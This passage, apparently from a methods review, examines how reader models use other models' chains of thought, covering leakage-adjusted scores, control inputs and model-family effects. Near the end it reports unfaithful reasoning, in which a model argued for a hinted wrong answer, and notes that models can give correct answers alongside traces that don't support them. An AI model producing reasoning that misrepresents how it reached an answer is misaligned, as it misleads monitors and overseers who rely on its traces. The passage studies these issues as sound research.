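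Luck accounts for some of the 494. Each result is the majority answer from five runs, so a reader that solves a problem 40% of the time without help has a 68% chance of getting fewer than three of the five runs right with no prefix. Even if the text doesn't help, the reader has an 85% chance of getting at least three runs right on at least one of the next five prefixes. The analysis would then credit the prefix with a success that came from extra attempts. Running the reader as many times without a prefix as it runs across all the prefixes would remove this advantage.

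Even so, chance is unlikely to explain most of the early successes. The weakest reader fails most AIME problems when it reasons alone, and extra attempts rarely help on problems that a reader almost never solves.

Another DeepSeek judge classified the 494 prefixes by content. It labelled 235 approach-level, meaning that the text mainly set up a way to solve the problem, and 234 derivation-level, meaning that the text already contained an intermediate result. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. One approach-level prefix, for a game in which players remove one or four tokens, contains a definition of losing positions and a plan to compute them from small cases. A derivation-level prefix, for a problem about three numbers that sum to 300, already reduces the condition to 100(*ab* + *bc* + *ca*) − *abc* = 2,000,000.

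The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, so the near-even split is approximate. Still, in about half the cases the reader apparently had to do most of the derivation itself once it had a method, so it is hard to argue that the reader only ever finishes a nearly complete calculation. It is debatable whether this counts as recovering the writer's reasoning, because the reader may have completed the solution differently.

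On ZebraLogic, 77.1% of first successes under free continuation came before the complete solution appeared. Readers had seen 37.7% of the entries on average, less than half the share for forced answers. On MMLU-Pro, Cheng and colleagues do not attribute early successes to the trace, because readers already do well there without one.

A study of unnecessary reasoning shows how easily a model's prior knowledge can be mistaken for help from the trace. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took correct traces from four reasoning models on school arithmetic and competition mathematics. They made the model that wrote each trace answer from only the first step, then the first two steps, and so on. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step was enough for a correct answer on at least half of the traces, though the average trace length ranged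 from 5 to 62 steps.

Zhai and colleagues interpret the later steps as redundant. But their shortest prefix contains one step, so they did not measure how the model that wrote the steps would answer without any. If it could already answer the question, the first step was redundant too. This is more likely because the study includes only traces that led the same model to the right answer.

Zhai and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini as an outside reader, which generally needed more of the trace. On school arithmetic, Qwen3-30B could do without 90.6% of the steps in its own traces, but GPT-4o-mini could do without only 33.5%. They suggest that Qwen3 is well suited to its own style of reasoning. Qwen3 may also be better than GPT-4o-mini at answering these questions without any working. Running both models with no prefix would help decide between the two explanations.

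### Agreement among readers as a stopping signal

In practice, nobody has the correct answer to check against, so Cheng and colleagues asked whether agreement among several readers can show when a partial trace is already sufficient. If it can, a developer could stop an expensive writer early and use the readers' shared answer.

They simulated two rules on the stored traces. The one-step rule stops at the first prefix from which all the readers give the same answer. The two-step rule requires them to give that answer for two prefixes in a row. If the readers never agree, both rules use the complete trace. The table shows the results for forced answers on AIME and compares accuracy with the writer's own.

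| Readers | Rule | Change in accuracy (points) | Trace used (%) | Agreements after leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One-step | −26.95 | 51.24 | 42.27 |
| 2 | Two-step | −5.67 | 74.01 | 82.08 |
| 3 | One-step | −16.45 | 63.06 | 58.77 |
| 3 | Two-step | −0.75 | 79.18 | 89.14 |
| 4 | One-step | −11.93 | 67.83 | 66.89 |
| 4 | Two-step | +1.51 | 81.56 | 91.67 |

Even when four readers agreed, a third of the one-step agreements came before the trace had stated the answer, and stopping there lowered accuracy by almost 12 points. The readers are not independent, because they all see the same prefix and a misleading passage can push them all toward the same answer. If small readers tend to copy the last number presented as a result, as Liu's findings suggest, they will agree on whatever intermediate result ends the prefix. The next segment usually ends with a different number, so the agreement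 disappears and the two-step rule filters it out.

The two-step rule also stops later by design, which would raise the share of agreements after leakage even if persistence were uninformative. With four readers, it uses 14 percentage points more of the trace. For forced answers on AIME, then, the rule mostly detects that the answer has appeared in the text. A search for a stated conclusion might detect this without the readers.

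Agreement is more useful when readers can continue reasoning. With four readers and the two-step rule, using 73.67% of the trace lowered accuracy on AIME by only 0.74 points. The actual saving is smaller, because that percentage excludes the text the four readers generate.

Some of the published savings on MMLU-Pro must be wrong. Under free continuation with two readers, the paper reports stopping after 57.41% of the trace with the one-step rule and 40.84% with the two-step rule. The two-step rule can't stop earlier, because readers must agree once before they can agree twice in a row. The forced figures don't have this problem. In that setting, two readers agreed after only 30.45% of the trace on average, and accuracy fell by 23.66 points, which suggests that readers often pick the same wrong option before the trace has given them much information.

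### Separating the trace from the reader's own leanings

Using every model as both writer and reader allows a direct comparison of how much each role influences the answer. Chen, Hu and colleagues did this in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) with seven open-weight models of 20 to 70 billion parameters, which gives 49 combinations. Their questions come from ChaosNLI, a set of ambiguous language problems, each labelled by 100 people. In two parts, MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, αNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for a sequence of events.

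A forced answer at each tenth of the trace gave the researchers an accuracy score for every combination, with the most common human label as the correct answer. They then used analysis of variance, which divides the differences among the 49 scores into parts:

- Score = overall average + effect of the reader + effect of the trace + remainder
- Share due to the trace = sum of squares for the trace effect ÷ total sum of squares

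The sum of squares measures how widely the scores spread. If accuracy depended only on who wrote the trace, the trace's share would be 100%. The percentages for accuracy were:

| Trace supplied | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 32.4 | 41.7 |
| 80% | 38.3 | 33.2 | 76.2 |
| 90% | 65.2 | 43.9 | 83.5 |
| 100% | 99.5 | 98.6 | 99.4 |

With the complete trace, it hardly matters which model reads it. The final 99% is less striking than it sounds because it is a share of differences that had become small. With their own traces, the seven models' accuracy on αNLI ranged only from 86.0% to 89.0%. But the trace removed almost all of the variation in their accuracy on MNLI, which had ranged from 43.7% to 73.4% before they read any trace.

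Readers given the same trace had nearly identical accuracy, and prior knowledge can't explain this convergence. Five of the seven models did worse on MNLI after reasoning than before it. The Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.4% with no trace, while OLMo scored 60.9% with its own traces. The Qwen model must therefore have changed many correct answers to wrong ones when it read OLMo's traces.

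The timing suggests that readers copied the answer, at least on SNLI, where the trace's share of the variation more than doubled in the last tenth of the text. Chen and colleagues attribute this late jump to the explicit conclusions at the end of most traces, such as "Therefore, A is correct". They give a few examples but acknowledge that they haven't tested this explanation by changing the format. On αNLI, the trace already accounted for most of the variation 60% of the way through, so readers were either following the argument or picking up a preference the writer had expressed early.

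Chen and colleagues also compared each model's probabilities for the options with the proportions of people who chose them. The distance between the two distributions depended more on the reader than on the trace. With complete traces, the reader accounted for 83.3% of the variation in this distance on MNLI, 67.7% on SNLI and 76.9% on αNLI.

Chen and colleagues' method of calculating probabilities could inflate these figures. A model gives each option a raw score, and the usual conversion to probabilities depends only on the differences between scores. Chen and colleagues instead divide each score by the total. Scores of 30, 25 and 20 become 40%, 33% and 27%, whereas the usual conversion would give the first option over 99%. Adding 10 to every score would change their percentages but not the usual ones. A reader whose raw scores are all high would therefore look different from other readers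 even if the differences between its scores were the same as theirs. A check on MNLI with a flattened version of the usual conversion still gave the reader 77.1%, though differences in the scale of the scores could also affect that version.

A model's ranking of the options avoids this problem because neither conversion changes it. The reader accounted for 71.1% of the variation in how well this ranking matched the human ranking on MNLI and 81.7% on SNLI, so the abstract's figure of "over 80%" for ranking holds only on SNLI. αNLI has only two options, so the choice fixes the ranking, and the trace determined it almost completely. With three options, a reader can take its first choice from the trace and still order the other two according to its own tendencies.

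## Correcting the score for copied answers and prior knowledge

An agreement score counts every match between reader and writer, including matches the reader would have reached alone and answers it copied. The simplest correction deals only with the first kind. Let *A* be agreement with the trace and *B* agreement without it, both as fractions. Then:

- Normalised gain = (*A* − *B*) ÷ (1 − *B*)

The numerator is the reader's improvement, and the denominator is the most it could have improved. A reader that goes from 60% to 80% gains 20 of the 40 available points, so its normalised gain is 0.5. A reader that goes from 20% to 40% also gains 20 points, but 80 were available, so its normalised gain is only 0.25.

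The correction matters most when comparing readers or sets of questions. If one reader gets several writers' traces for the same questions, and every trace leads to the right answer, *B* is the same for all the writers, so normalising changes their scores but not their order.

### When normalised gain misleads

When the baseline is high, the score depends on very few questions. A reader that already matches the writer on 190 of 200 questions gets a normalised gain of 0.30 from three more matches. A reader that starts at 20 of 200 needs 54 more matches for the same score.

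The formula also sets the maximum at 100%, which may be wrong when the score is accuracy. In the medical calculations that Pal and colleagues used, full traces from gpt-oss-20b raised average accuracy over the five readers from 29.4% to 40.6%, a normalised gain of 0.16. But gpt-oss-20b itself got only 43% right, so a reader that copied all its answers would also score 43%. With 43% as the maximum, the normalised gain is 0.82.

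A net gain can also hide losses. Suppose a reader matches the writer on 60 of 100 questions without a trace. Traces from one model add 20 matches and remove none, while traces from another add 35 and remove 15. Both bring the reader to 80 matches, for a gain of 0.5, but the second model's traces remove a quarter of the reader's original matches. Aggarwal and colleagues treat this as a separate question, because a trace that changes a reader's answer from right to wrong is unsafe even if the average improves. Pal and colleagues likewise count how often a trace turns wrong answers into right ones and how often it does the reverse.

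Changes in the baseline can lower the score even when the text is as informative as before. The same problem can affect Normalized Simulatability Gain, a related measure introduced in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). For this measure, a predictor model reads another model's explanation of one answer and predicts how that model will answer a related question. *Self-CTRL* (2026) used the measure on models trained to behave consistently with rules they had stated. Training the behaviour raised the accuracy of a predictor that never saw the rule from 73.0% to 78.5%. If a predictor that saw the rule scored 85% both before and after training, the normalised gain would fall from 0.44 to 0.30, even though the rule supported equally good predictions.

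*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the term "forward simulation" for predicting the answer to the original question and "counterfactual simulation" for predicting answers to a related question. A transplant is closer to forward simulation. Counterfactual simulation offers some protection against copying, because the answer in the text belongs to a different question, but this protection fails when the model gives the same answer to both questions. Counterfactual simulation also measures whether an explanation describes the model's general behaviour, which a trace for one problem may not do.

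Normalised gain on the original question offers no such protection. A reader that copies every answer gets a perfect 1.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Researchers faced the same problem before reasoning models existed, when they evaluated short written explanations that models gave for their answers. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether such an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. They trained a small language model, T5-Base, as the observer. During training they randomly withheld either the question or the explanation, so that the same observer could later answer from both or from either one alone.

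In the notation used earlier, *w* is the writer's answer, *r* is the reader's answer with the explanation and *b* is its answer from the question alone. Let *e* be its answer from the explanation alone, and let square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. For each question:

- Effect of the explanation: *d* = [*r* = *w*] − [*b* = *w*]
- Leaking explanation: *e* = *w*
- Non-leaking explanation: *e* ≠ *w*

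The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, gives the two groups equal weight:

- LAS = ½ × (mean of *d* over leaking cases) + ½ × (mean of *d* over non-leaking cases)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise agreement by 30 points on average, while the other ten lower it by 20. The ordinary average is a gain of 25 points, but LAS is only 5 because it weights the two groups equally. The ten explanations that mislead the reader therefore count as much as the 90 that leak.

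On CommonsenseQA, one model wrote each explanation after choosing its answer. Given its explanations, the observer matched the model's answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% for human answers and explanations. After the adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero.

But equal weighting can make the score depend heavily on a few examples. Hase and colleagues estimate that 97% of the human explanations for SNLI leaked the answer, so the remaining 3% determined half the score. The grouping was also unreliable. When three of the researchers took the observer's place on 600 examples, they could predict the answer from the explanation alone in 87 (41%) of the 214 cases that the T5 observer had classed as non-leaking.

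A more basic difficulty with long traces is that a reader may be able to work out the answer from the text alone. A trace that reads "Four packs of six make 24 pencils. She gives away 5" never states 19, but anyone can calculate it without seeing the question. LAS would class this trace as leaking, along with "The answer is 19". The more complete a derivation is, the more likely LAS is to class it as leaking.

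*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses almost the same test for the opposite purpose. The reader sees a trace for a school arithmetic problem, but not the problem itself. The trace is cut off before the answer, and the reader predicts the number it is leading to. The paper counts success as evidence that the trace is legible. That seems the better interpretation for mathematics, as long as the cut really comes before the answer. A correct prediction from the text alone shows that the text is enough to recover the answer, but not whether the reader copied the answer or calculated it.

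### Usable information and REV

In ordinary information theory, a correct trace for an arithmetic problem adds no information about the answer, because the question already determines it. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out that 4 × 6 − 5 is 19 without the trace. Usable information accounts for the reader's limits by measuring how much a text helps a particular kind of model, such as fine-tuned versions of T5, predict the answer. The same trace can therefore contain more usable information for one reader than for another.

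The conditional version measures what an explanation adds to some other text that the reader already has:

- Usable information = uncertainty with the other text − uncertainty with the other text and the explanation

Uncertainty here is the lowest average value of −log *P*(answer) that any model of the chosen kind can achieve. It is zero if the model always gives the right answer a probability of 1.

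Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, chose an empty restatement as the other text. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." It contains the answer but no reason for it. They trained one T5 model on restatements and another on restatements together with human explanations. The score for a single explanation is:

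- REV = log *P*(answer | restatement and explanation) − log *P*(answer | restatement)

A positive score means the explanation supports the answer and adds something to the restatement. A score near zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it makes the answer less likely. If the answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, REV is 0.47 using natural logarithms.

Chen and colleagues also applied REV to short chains of thought from GPT-3 and LaMDA on commonsense questions. GPT-3 got 77% right and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were close, at 0.92 and 0.99. The scores were also similar for right and wrong answers. A good argument for a wrong answer can therefore score highly on REV, as it can on agreement.

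With this baseline, even an excellent explanation scores near zero if the restatement already makes the first T5 model sure of the answer. This may partly explain why human explanations scored 0.79 on one set of commonsense questions but only 0.08 on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to formulaic explanations of the form "A implies B", but a restatement such as "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" also reveals which of the three labels is correct.

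### RORA and the problem with blanks

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tried to neutralise the leaking words themselves. Their method has several steps:

1. A very simple model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The words it relies on most, averaged over the whole data set, count as leaking words, on the assumption that a model this simple can't follow reasoning.
2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, while the question and the true answer stay the same.
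3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty unless one way of predicting works well on every version. Because the rewritten words no longer go with the true answer, the evaluator learns to ignore them.

The final score is the average log-probability of the right answer with the explanation, minus the average from a similar model that sees only the question. Jiang and colleagues tested it on yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, for which people had supplied relevant facts. The measures use different scales, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

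| Explanation | RORA | RORA without the leakage steps | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.145 | Undefined |
| Question and answer merged into a statement | 0.043 | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| Answer alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.147 | Undefined |

Only the full method gives the facts about the same score with and without the answer, and scores both versions above the empty texts. LAS is undefined in two rows because the observer classed every explanation as leaking, so there is no non-leaking group to average. REV scores the bare answer above the human-written facts.

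The score still depends on the evaluator model. When Jiang and colleagues replaced T5-Base with the larger DeBERTa-V3, the score for the same human-written facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381. RORA also doesn't measure whether an explanation is true.

Blanking out the leaking words isn't enough, because the rest of the sentence can still hint at them. In "Maya [blank] give her pencils away", the verb form suggests that the missing words are "did not", since otherwise the sentence would have "gave". Models in the pilot experiments learned to use such clues. Rewriting the words produces natural sentences and removes most of these clues.

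### Applying these measures to long traces

None of the four main transplant studies reports LAS, REV or RORA. All three measures were developed for explanations a few sentences long, and they use an evaluator trained on explanations for the same task, so they show what a reader can extract after training. The transplant studies use existing models without further training, which is closer to how a monitor or a second model in a software system would read the text.

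RORA's first step would also need changes for competition mathematics. A single list of leaking words works for yes-or-no questions, because "true" and "false" leak the answer everywhere, but on AIME problems a number that gives away one answer is harmless in most other traces. It is also hard to argue that anything a simple model can use must be a shortcut if the final readers are themselves small models.

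Roytburg and colleagues score only the prefixes before the first stated answer, a correction that is better suited to long text. Cutting the trace leaves no blanks for the reader to exploit, but it discards all the later reasoning, including any useful checks.

### Control inputs

An experimenter can run the reader on several altered inputs instead of adjusting a single score. Each comparison tests a different explanation for the original agreement.

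| Input | What it can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Empty trace | If agreement falls, prior ability alone doesn't explain the score | The reader copied the answer |
| Answer alone | If agreement is well below the full-trace score, copying alone doesn't explain it | If agreement is just as high, the reader may still have used the steps in the full trace |
| Trace with the answer removed | If a gain remains, the reader didn't need a stated answer | The reader only finished the last step or used a clue the edit left |
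| Shuffled trace | If agreement falls, the right words and numbers aren't enough without their order | The answer appears in the shuffled text, or the reader can restore the order |
| Unrelated trace | If the real trace does better, extra text in the right format isn't enough | The unrelated text distracted the reader |
| Paraphrased trace | If agreement holds, the gain doesn't depend on exact wording | The paraphrasing model added or repaired a step |

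A baseline with an empty trace can still include reasoning. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) studies models that answer questions about text in images. When the researchers left GLM-4.1V's thinking section empty, the model could still reason inside its answer, so they also had to write the opening of the answer.

The same study makes an answer-alone condition more informative by comparing two edited traces. One keeps only the answer words from the passages it quotes, and the other keeps the same number of other quoted words. If only the first helps, the benefit comes from the answer rather than from having a few relevant words. The candidate answers without any evidence were enough to identify the right one 63% to 78% of the time, so the researchers also report results separately for the questions that could not be answered this way.

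An unrelated trace is a less neutral baseline than an empty one. In Li and Goyal's experiments, the opening of a trace for another question often kept models from solving problems they could otherwise solve. Comparing a real trace with an unrelated one would then count harm from the distraction as help from the reasoning. The empty-trace result shows whether this has happened.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives a reason to run the control anyway. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems still solved 82% of problems similar to those in training, though they never wrote a valid trace. This shows that a model can give correct answers alongside text that doesn't support them. The result concerns training, so it doesn't predict what a transplant would do.

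### What removing the answer leaves behind

Removing the answer is the least reliable of these edits. Pal and colleagues told o4-mini to delete sentences that directly state the "final answer, solution, result, or conclusion" and keep every hint as written. This instruction can remove too much, because "result" could also cover intermediate results. It can also leave in hints that give the answer after one simple calculation, such as "subtract 5 from 24".

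Other remnants of the answer are easy to miss. A trace may contain a check such as "19 + 5 = 24", the number written as a word, or a rejection of every option except one. On logic-grid puzzles, where Cheng and colleagues found that partial answers drive much of the transfer, deleting the complete solution can leave nearly every entry elsewhere in the trace.

Averaged over the five readers on the medical calculations, the edited traces from gpt-oss-20b kept 89% of the gain over an empty trace, DAPO's kept 77% and QwQ's kept 68%. These percentages are rough because there were only 100 problems. The readers got most of the gain without the deleted sentences, but the edited traces may still have contained the step just before the answer, so the percentages don't measure how much reasoning the readers did. Pal and colleagues also didn't test the answer alone, so we can't tell whether it would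 have worked as well as the full trace.

A better test would remove the text in stages: first the stated answer, then the operation that produces it, then the step before that. If agreement drops sharply at the second stage, the reader was mostly finishing a calculation, but if it falls slowly, the earlier steps were helping too.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a reader answers 200 questions under four conditions, and the experimenter counts how many of its answers match the writer's. The reader matches on 110 questions without seeing any chain of thought, so it could gain at most 90 more.

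| Input | Matches | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 110 | – | – |
| Question and full trace | 180 | 70 | 70 ÷ 90 = 0.78 |
| Question and answer alone | 176 | 66 | 66 ÷ 90 = 0.73 |
| Question and trace with the answer removed | 150 | 40 | 40 ÷ 90 = 0.44 |

The 70 extra matches can't be divided between copying and the rest of the trace. On many questions, either the answer or the remaining text is enough, and the result with the full trace doesn't show which one the reader used. Attributing 66 of the matches (94%) to copying and 40 (57%) to the rest of the trace would therefore count some matches twice, and the shares would add up to 151%.

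The value of the reasoning therefore depends on whether the answer is also stated. Without a stated answer, the reasoning adds 40 matches (110 to 150). With one, it adds only 4 (176 to 180), or 0.17 of the 24 still possible (4 ÷ 24). The second comparison resembles REV, because the baseline already contains the answer, while the first is closer to what RORA is meant to measure. Averaging over both cases attributes 22 matches to the reasoning and 48 to the answer. These add up to the total gain of 70, but this way of dividing it doesn't describe what the reader did.

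The difference of 4 is also too small to rely on. Even if the full trace gained four matches over the bare answer and lost none, a two-sided sign test would give *p* = 0.125, and any losses would weaken the evidence. The gain of 40 is much more reliable. Even in the least favourable case, where the edited trace added 90 matches and lost 50, chance would produce an imbalance that large only about once in a thousand experiments.

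The experimenter can conclude that the text left after the edit helped this reader match the writer on at least 40 questions it had missed alone. The high score with the full trace adds no further evidence, because the reader scores almost as well when given only the answer. The 40 matches also don't show that the reader followed a long argument. If removing the last operation as well lowered the count from 150 to 115, most of the gain would have come from a single calculation.

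## Whether related models agree more

Two models are related if they share base weights (the numbers a model has after its general training) or training data, or if both learned from a third model's outputs. Related models may skip the same steps and make the same guesses, so a match between their answers is weaker evidence about the chain of thought than a match between unrelated models' answers.

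Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether the model reading a chain of thought is related to the model that wrote it. *Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that model family plays "a decisive role" in whether one model can continue another's reasoning, and *CoT-X* reports that traces transfer best within a family. But Roytburg and colleagues found that writer models rank in much the same order whichever model reads their reasoning. Where the published numbers allow an estimate, the advantage of a related reader ranges from nothing to about 17 percentage points, and the highest figure comes from an unreviewed blog post with 36 problems. An advantage of a few points seems likely, which is much less than a reader gains from a better writer.

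### Relatedness and skill

A reader model may do well with a related model's trace because the writer is good, not because the two are related. *Better Thinking or a Bigger Model?* (Khalafyan, 2025) shows how much the writer can matter. Five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each wrote a trace for each of the 448 GPQA science questions. Each model then read every trace and answered with a single letter. Replacing the smallest writer with the largest raised accuracy by 36 to 40 points, depending on the reader, compared with only 5 to 12 points for replacing the smallest reader with the largest.

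The smallest model got 54.2% right with traces from the largest, while the largest got 20.5% right with traces from the smallest. Guessing would give about 25%. The smallest model's traces averaged 14,566 tokens, so some may not have reached a conclusion, or may have left the model reading them unable to give a usable answer.

All five models belong to one family. Khalafyan chose them partly because they divide text into tokens in the same way, which removes one source of error but also means that the experiment can't compare related readers with unrelated ones. It can test the closest relationship of all, that of a model with itself. The five models averaged 37.6% with their own traces and 37.5% with traces from the other sizes, so reading its own words gave a model no visible advantage. (The paper puts the uncertainty of each score at about 0.06 points, but with 448 questions the standard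 error is about 2 points.)

To measure relatedness across families, an experimenter needs writers and readers from both. Let XY be the score of family Y's readers when they get family X's traces, and likewise for the other combinations. Then:

- Relatedness effect = ½ × (XX + YY) − ½ × (XY + YX)

If family X has better writers, XX and XY both rise, so the improvement cancels out. The same happens if one family has better readers. Suppose X's writers raise scores by 20 points more than Y's, X's readers raise them by 10 points more, and relatedness has no effect. The scores might be 70 for XX, 60 for XY, 50 for YX and 40 for YY. Related and unrelated pairs both average 55, so the formula correctly gives zero. Someone who tested only X's readers would find that they scored 20 points higher on related traces, and might wrongly attribute the difference to relatedness.

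Bachmann and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B gained most from Qwen3-32B's traces. With only one reader model, we can't tell whether this was because the two models are closely related or because Qwen3-32B's traces were simply the most helpful.

### Continuing a partial solution

Lu and colleagues used models from the same two families to write solutions and to complete them, so the formula applies to their results. Google's Gemma-3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B each wrote solutions to the 5,000 test problems in MATH. The researchers cut every solution at three points and gave the question and the partial solution to a smaller model from each family, which wrote the rest. They placed the cuts by adding up how improbable each token was under the model that wrote it and stopping at 25%, 50% and 75% of the total, so the 25% cut need not fall a quarter of the way through the text.

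The table gives the percentage of problems that each reader solved.

| Writer | Reader | Reader alone | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-1B (related) | 36.3 | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-3-1B | 36.3 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B (related) | 47.8 | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 |

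The relatedness effect is 2.1 points at the first cut, 2.2 at the second and −0.2 at the third. With 5,000 problems, 2 points is probably more than chance variation between problems. But each family has only one writer and one reader, so a peculiarity of any one model could produce an effect this large.

These figures suggest that model family is not decisive. Gemma-3-1B solves 36.3% of the problems without help, and it scored almost exactly the same when it continued Llama-3.1-70B's solutions from the first cut. Lu and colleagues attribute that score, which is about 40% below what Llama-3.1-70B achieved alone, to a mismatch between families, but the mismatched text did not lower it. The related reader, Llama-3.1-8B, fell 5.6 points below its own unaided score when it continued the same solutions.

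Two of the paper's measures contribute to the confusion. One of them, Cross-Model Degradation, is the drop from the writer's accuracy to the reader's, divided by the writer's accuracy. A weak reader therefore looks incompatible with the writer even if it uses the text well. Llama-3.1-8B does better than Gemma-3-1B on this measure with both writers at every cut, as expected of the stronger reader.

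The other measure, Normalized Relative Gain, is meant to show how far the combined solution improves on a model's own accuracy. For Gemma-3-1B continuing Gemma-3-4B from the first cut, the paper reports a gain of 0.3678, against 0.3196 for the Llama reader, and takes the difference as evidence for family compatibility. But applying the paper's formula to its published accuracies doesn't give those values. Relative to their unaided accuracies, Gemma-3-1B gained 15% and the Llama reader lost 9%. With Llama-3.1-70B's text, Gemma-3-1B lost less than 1% and the related Llama reader lost 12%. So Gemma-3-1B did better than the Llama reader on this comparison with either family's text, probably because it had more to gain from help.

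### DeepSeek and Qwen traces

*CoT-X* covers many more pairs, 64 in all, because each of its eight models served as both writer and reader. Four are from DeepSeek (1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and four from Qwen3 (1.7, 8, 14 and 32 billion). They answered 7,501 five-option questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. The readers got traces shortened to between 64 and 1,024 tokens, because the project aimed to let a cheap model reuse an expensive model's reasoning.

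The paper reports that pairs of models from the same family were consistently stronger. Between families, DeepSeek traces worked better for Qwen3 readers than Qwen3 traces did for DeepSeek readers. The results appear in a heat map, and the discussion of it gives no average for the four combinations of family, so it indicates which combinations did better, but not by how much.

The unevenness probably arises because Qwen3 models are far better at these questions, and has little to do with compatibility. Working alone, Qwen3-8B scored more than 40 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which got 23.2% of the Japanese questions right when guessing would give 20%. Any measure based on accuracy will therefore look better when the Qwen3 model is the reader.

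Skill could also explain why Qwen3 readers did best with Qwen3 traces, since those came from the better writers. The DeepSeek readers are more informative. If they did better with traces from other DeepSeek models than with traces from the much stronger Qwen3 models, relatedness must have outweighed a large difference in quality. The paper's description implies that they did, but confirming it would require the averages. Those averages should exclude the eight pairs in which a model read its own trace, because these make up a quarter of the same-family group.

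Qwen3-32B shortened every trace by selecting the important passages and writing short bridges between them, which complicates the comparison further. The shortened DeepSeek traces therefore included some text written by a Qwen model, which may have suited the Qwen3 readers. The shortening may also have hidden part of the family effect by making all the traces more alike.

*CoT-X* favours the second possibility. It reports that rewriting a trace had the largest advantage over cutting it off when the reader was small or came from the other family, and infers that a trace's form still reflects its source. This is plausible, but weak pairs also have the most room to improve, so rewriting might have helped them most even if style made no difference.

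### One writer and two small readers

The clearest published difference between a closely related model and a more distant one comes from the blog post *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*. It reuses traces from Macar and colleagues' experiment, in which a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model argued for a hinted wrong answer, and gives them to two other models, again without the hint. One is a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that, like the 14-billion-parameter one, was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The other is Qwen3-1.7B, which had different training.

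The readers continued from each prefix 100 times. Removing duplicate questions left 36 problems, 28 of which also have published results for the 14B model. The post's control is the same test on correct traces that the 14B model wrote without a hint, with 37 problems and 25 continuations from each prefix. The table shows how often each reader gave the answer the trace supported.

| Reader | Type of trace | No trace (%) | Whole trace (%) | Rise (points) |
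|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B DeepSeek model (the writer) | Hinted | 30.3 | 99.3 | 69.0 |
| 1.5B DeepSeek model | Hinted | 28.7 | 92.5 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Hinted | 30.6 | 77.1 | 46.5 |
| 1.5B DeepSeek model | Correct | 33.4 | 90.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correct | 36.4 | 84.1 | 47.6 |

With hinted traces, the rise was 17 points larger for the related reader than for Qwen3-1.7B, a model of about the same size. With correct traces, it was about 10 points larger. Because the related reader also follows correct traces more, a shared tendency toward these particular wrong answers doesn't fully explain the difference.

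The average for Qwen3-1.7B doesn't show how much its responses varied between problems. On most problems it followed the hinted trace almost every time, but on some its answers hardly changed. The post groups the 35 problems that appear in both versions of the test by how Qwen3-1.7B responded, though four didn't fit any group.

| Qwen3-1.7B's response | Problems | Follows hinted trace (%) | Follows correct trace (%) | Gives hinted answer unaided (%) | Gives correct answer unaided (%) |
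|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists the hinted trace | 7 | 15 | 98 | 1 | 49 |
| Resists the correct trace | 6 | 97 | 23 | 34 | 5 |
| Follows both | 18 | 96 | 97 | 41 | 33 |

The seven problems in the first row account for nearly all of the gap on hinted traces. If Qwen3-1.7B had followed the traces for those problems as often as the 1.5B DeepSeek model followed hinted traces on average, it would have scored about 92% overall, the same as the DeepSeek model.

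The post argues that Qwen3-1.7B resists a trace because it already prefers a different answer, and that it has no special ability to detect biased reasoning. The second row supports this, since the model resisted correct traces just as strongly. But an existing preference for the hinted answer can't be the whole explanation. In the group that followed both traces, the model gave the hinted answer unaided 41% of the time, more often than in the group that resisted the correct trace. In both resistant groups, the trace argued for an answer the model almost never gave by itself (1% of the time in one group and 5% in the other). A trace may shift a reader between answers it already considers much more easily than it can introduce a new one.

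The 1.5B DeepSeek model followed both kinds of trace on 29 of the 35 problems. One possible reason, acknowledged in the post, is how the problems were chosen. Macar and colleagues had kept only questions on which a hint shifted the 14B model's answers. Two models that learned from the same source may be uncertain about the same questions, so the 1.5B model's answers could also be easy to change on this set. Qwen3-1.7B may be confident about some of these questions and uncertain about others outside the set.

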